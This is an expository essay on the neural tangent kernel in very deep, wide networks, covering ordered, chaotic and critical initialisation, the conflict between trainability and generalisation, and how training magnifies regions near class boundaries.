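The neural tangent kernel explains why the geometry between inputs affects learning in very wide networks. Its entry Θ(a, b), the inner product of the parameter gradients for inputs a and b, determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training.

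For a squared-error loss, let r be the vector of errors on the training examples and η the learning rate. One step of gradient descent changes r to (I − ηΘ)r, so the component of the error along an eigenvector of Θ with eigenvalue μ is multiplied by 1 − ημ at each step. Training is stable only if η is below 2/μ_max, so the slowest component takes on the order of μ_max/μ_min steps to shrink. This ratio, the condition number of Θ, measures how hard the network is to train.

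The kernel grows with depth according to

Θ(a, b) → K(a, b) + χ(a, b) Θ(a, b)

where K(a, b) is the covariance of the two inputs' pre-activations in the new layer, and χ(a, b) = σw² E[φ'(u_a) φ'(u_b)] is the slope of the correlation map at their current correlation. For a = b, this slope is χ1. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out where the recursion leads in each phase.

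In the ordered phase, all entries of the kernel approach the same value, q*/(1 − χ1). The kernel then has one large eigenvalue, which corresponds to the average of the labels, and the others shrink roughly as χ1ᴸ. A deep ordered network can therefore learn the average label quickly, but the number of steps it needs to learn how the examples differ grows exponentially with depth. In theory, the network can still generalise, because the small differences between entries depend on the data.

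In the chaotic phase, the diagonal entries grow as χ1ᴸ while the off-diagonal entries settle at a finite value, so the kernel approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, whose condition number is one. The network can then fit every training example independently, but a training step on one example does not help it predict any other. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated outputs to similar inputs.

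This explains a result that the original hypothesis did not predict. In 2017 Philipp and colleagues trained deep tanh networks whose correlations had already lost all dependence on the data, and the networks fitted the training set but did not generalise. That result seems to conflict with Schoenholz and colleagues' failure to train chaotic networks. The learning rate may explain the difference, because in the chaotic phase it has to shrink exponentially with depth. For 300 tanh layers with χ1 = 1.11, it would have to be about 10¹³ times smaller than for a shallow network, but Schoenholz and colleagues searched learning rates only down to 10⁻⁶.

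### The kernel on the critical line

For a smooth activation function on the critical line, with q* above zero, the limit takes only a few lines to derive. On the diagonal χ1 is one, so each layer adds q* and the entry grows to q*L. For two different inputs, the decorrelation ε is about 1/(κℓ) at large depth ℓ. The slope of the correlation map there is 1 − 2κε, or 1 − 2/ℓ. Suppose the off-diagonal entry grows as a·q*ℓ for some constant a. The recursion then requires

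a q*(ℓ + 1) = q* + (1 − 2/ℓ) a q*ℓ

which simplifies to a = 1 − 2a, so a is 1/3. Every off-diagonal entry ends up a third as large as the diagonal ones, whichever two inputs it belongs to.

For m training examples, such a matrix has one eigenvalue of q*L(m + 2)/3, and the rest are 2q*L/3. Its condition number is therefore (m + 2)/2, in agreement with Xiao and colleagues. With 1,000 examples, the condition number is 501 at any depth. The largest stable learning rate falls only as 1/L. In this sense, critical initialisation makes arbitrarily deep networks trainable.

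Critical initialisation does not make deep networks useful at unlimited depth. The same compression that draws distant inputs together makes all off-diagonal entries of the kernel equal as depth grows. The kernel then no longer shows which inputs were alike, and the prediction for a new input approaches the average label, with a gap that shrinks as 1/L. The derivation assumes κℓ is large enough that ε no longer depends on its starting value, so a network with a small enough q* for its depth still has a kernel that depends on the data.

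Xiao and colleagues conclude that trainability and generalisation conflict in very deep, wide networks. They report that experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. The abstract describes large ranges of settings in which networks memorise the training set and fail completely on new data. Convolutional networks behaved like fully connected ones unless they averaged over positions before the output, and this averaging often improved generalisation.

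The end point of the line is an exception to this conflict. Combette and colleagues proved that the kernel there becomes proportional to the output correlations. For tanh, the constant of proportionality is 1/2. The kernel therefore has the same condition number as the correlation matrix, which stops depending on the depth, and its off-diagonal entries still show which inputs are alike.

The eigenvectors of this kernel are patterns across the data set. With inputs of moderate size, the output correlations stay close to the input correlations, so the network first learns the patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. Combette and colleagues use this to reinterpret spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth, slowly varying functions first. Their theory predicts that if the input features emphasise a higher frequency, the network learns that frequency before the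 low ones.

This control has a drawback. A kernel equal to the cosine similarity of the inputs is the kernel of a linear model on normalised data, so an extremely deep tanh network at the end point learns almost like a linear model, as long as its kernel stays frozen.

Combette and colleagues ran their numerical tests on untrained networks. With orthogonal weights, 256 neurons per layer and 128 layers, the kernel entries for 32 inputs followed the predicted proportionality for both sine and tanh activations. The researchers also give some practical evidence from sine networks that represent images or physical fields as functions of position. The original initialisation for these networks is chaotic and PyTorch's default is ordered. A critical initialisation, which the researchers had proposed separately, improved performance on a range of tasks.

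### Training changes the geometry

The frozen kernel is a property of infinitely wide networks. In finite networks, the weights move enough to change both the kernel and the distances between the network's representations of inputs. A classifier must increase the distance between two nearly identical images with different labels, because their outputs have to be clearly different.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues observed this stretching in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (2023). They measured the factor by which a network enlarges a small volume around each input. In a wide random network this factor is highly symmetric, as the conformal metric of the mean-field theory implies. After training, both small networks that separate points in a plane and deep image classifiers magnified the regions near the boundaries between classes.

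Preserving volume everywhere is therefore a sensible condition at the start of training, but trained networks generally don't satisfy it. For the same reason, measurements on trained weights cannot establish whether the network's initialisation was critical. Training may have raised a stretch factor near a class boundary from 1 to 1.2, for example. The test has to use the initial weights, or new ones drawn from the same distribution.

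In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), Vock and Meisel make the stronger claim that criticality matters throughout training, not only at the start. They examine dozens of published models and report that a decade of better architectures has moved networks closer to criticality, although the designers did not aim for it. They also link the declining performance of networks that learn one task after another to a loss of criticality, and report that training methods that maintain criticality help.

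The survey of published models is weak evidence that criticality after initialisation has a benefit of its own. Skip connections and normalisation stabilise gradients, and they also became common because they improved accuracy, so the two trends would appear together even if criticality had no such benefit. Experiments that intervene during training are more informative, but keeping a network near criticality also tends to keep its neurons out of saturation and its gradients within a usable range, and either effect could help the network keep learning.

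The claim is consistent with the magnification near class boundaries, because the stretch can average one while the network expands strongly near the boundaries and contracts inside each class, which is roughly what a good classifier needs. A decisive experiment would hold the average stretch at one in some networks and at slightly different values in others, while matching learning rate, saturation and accuracy at the start of the run.
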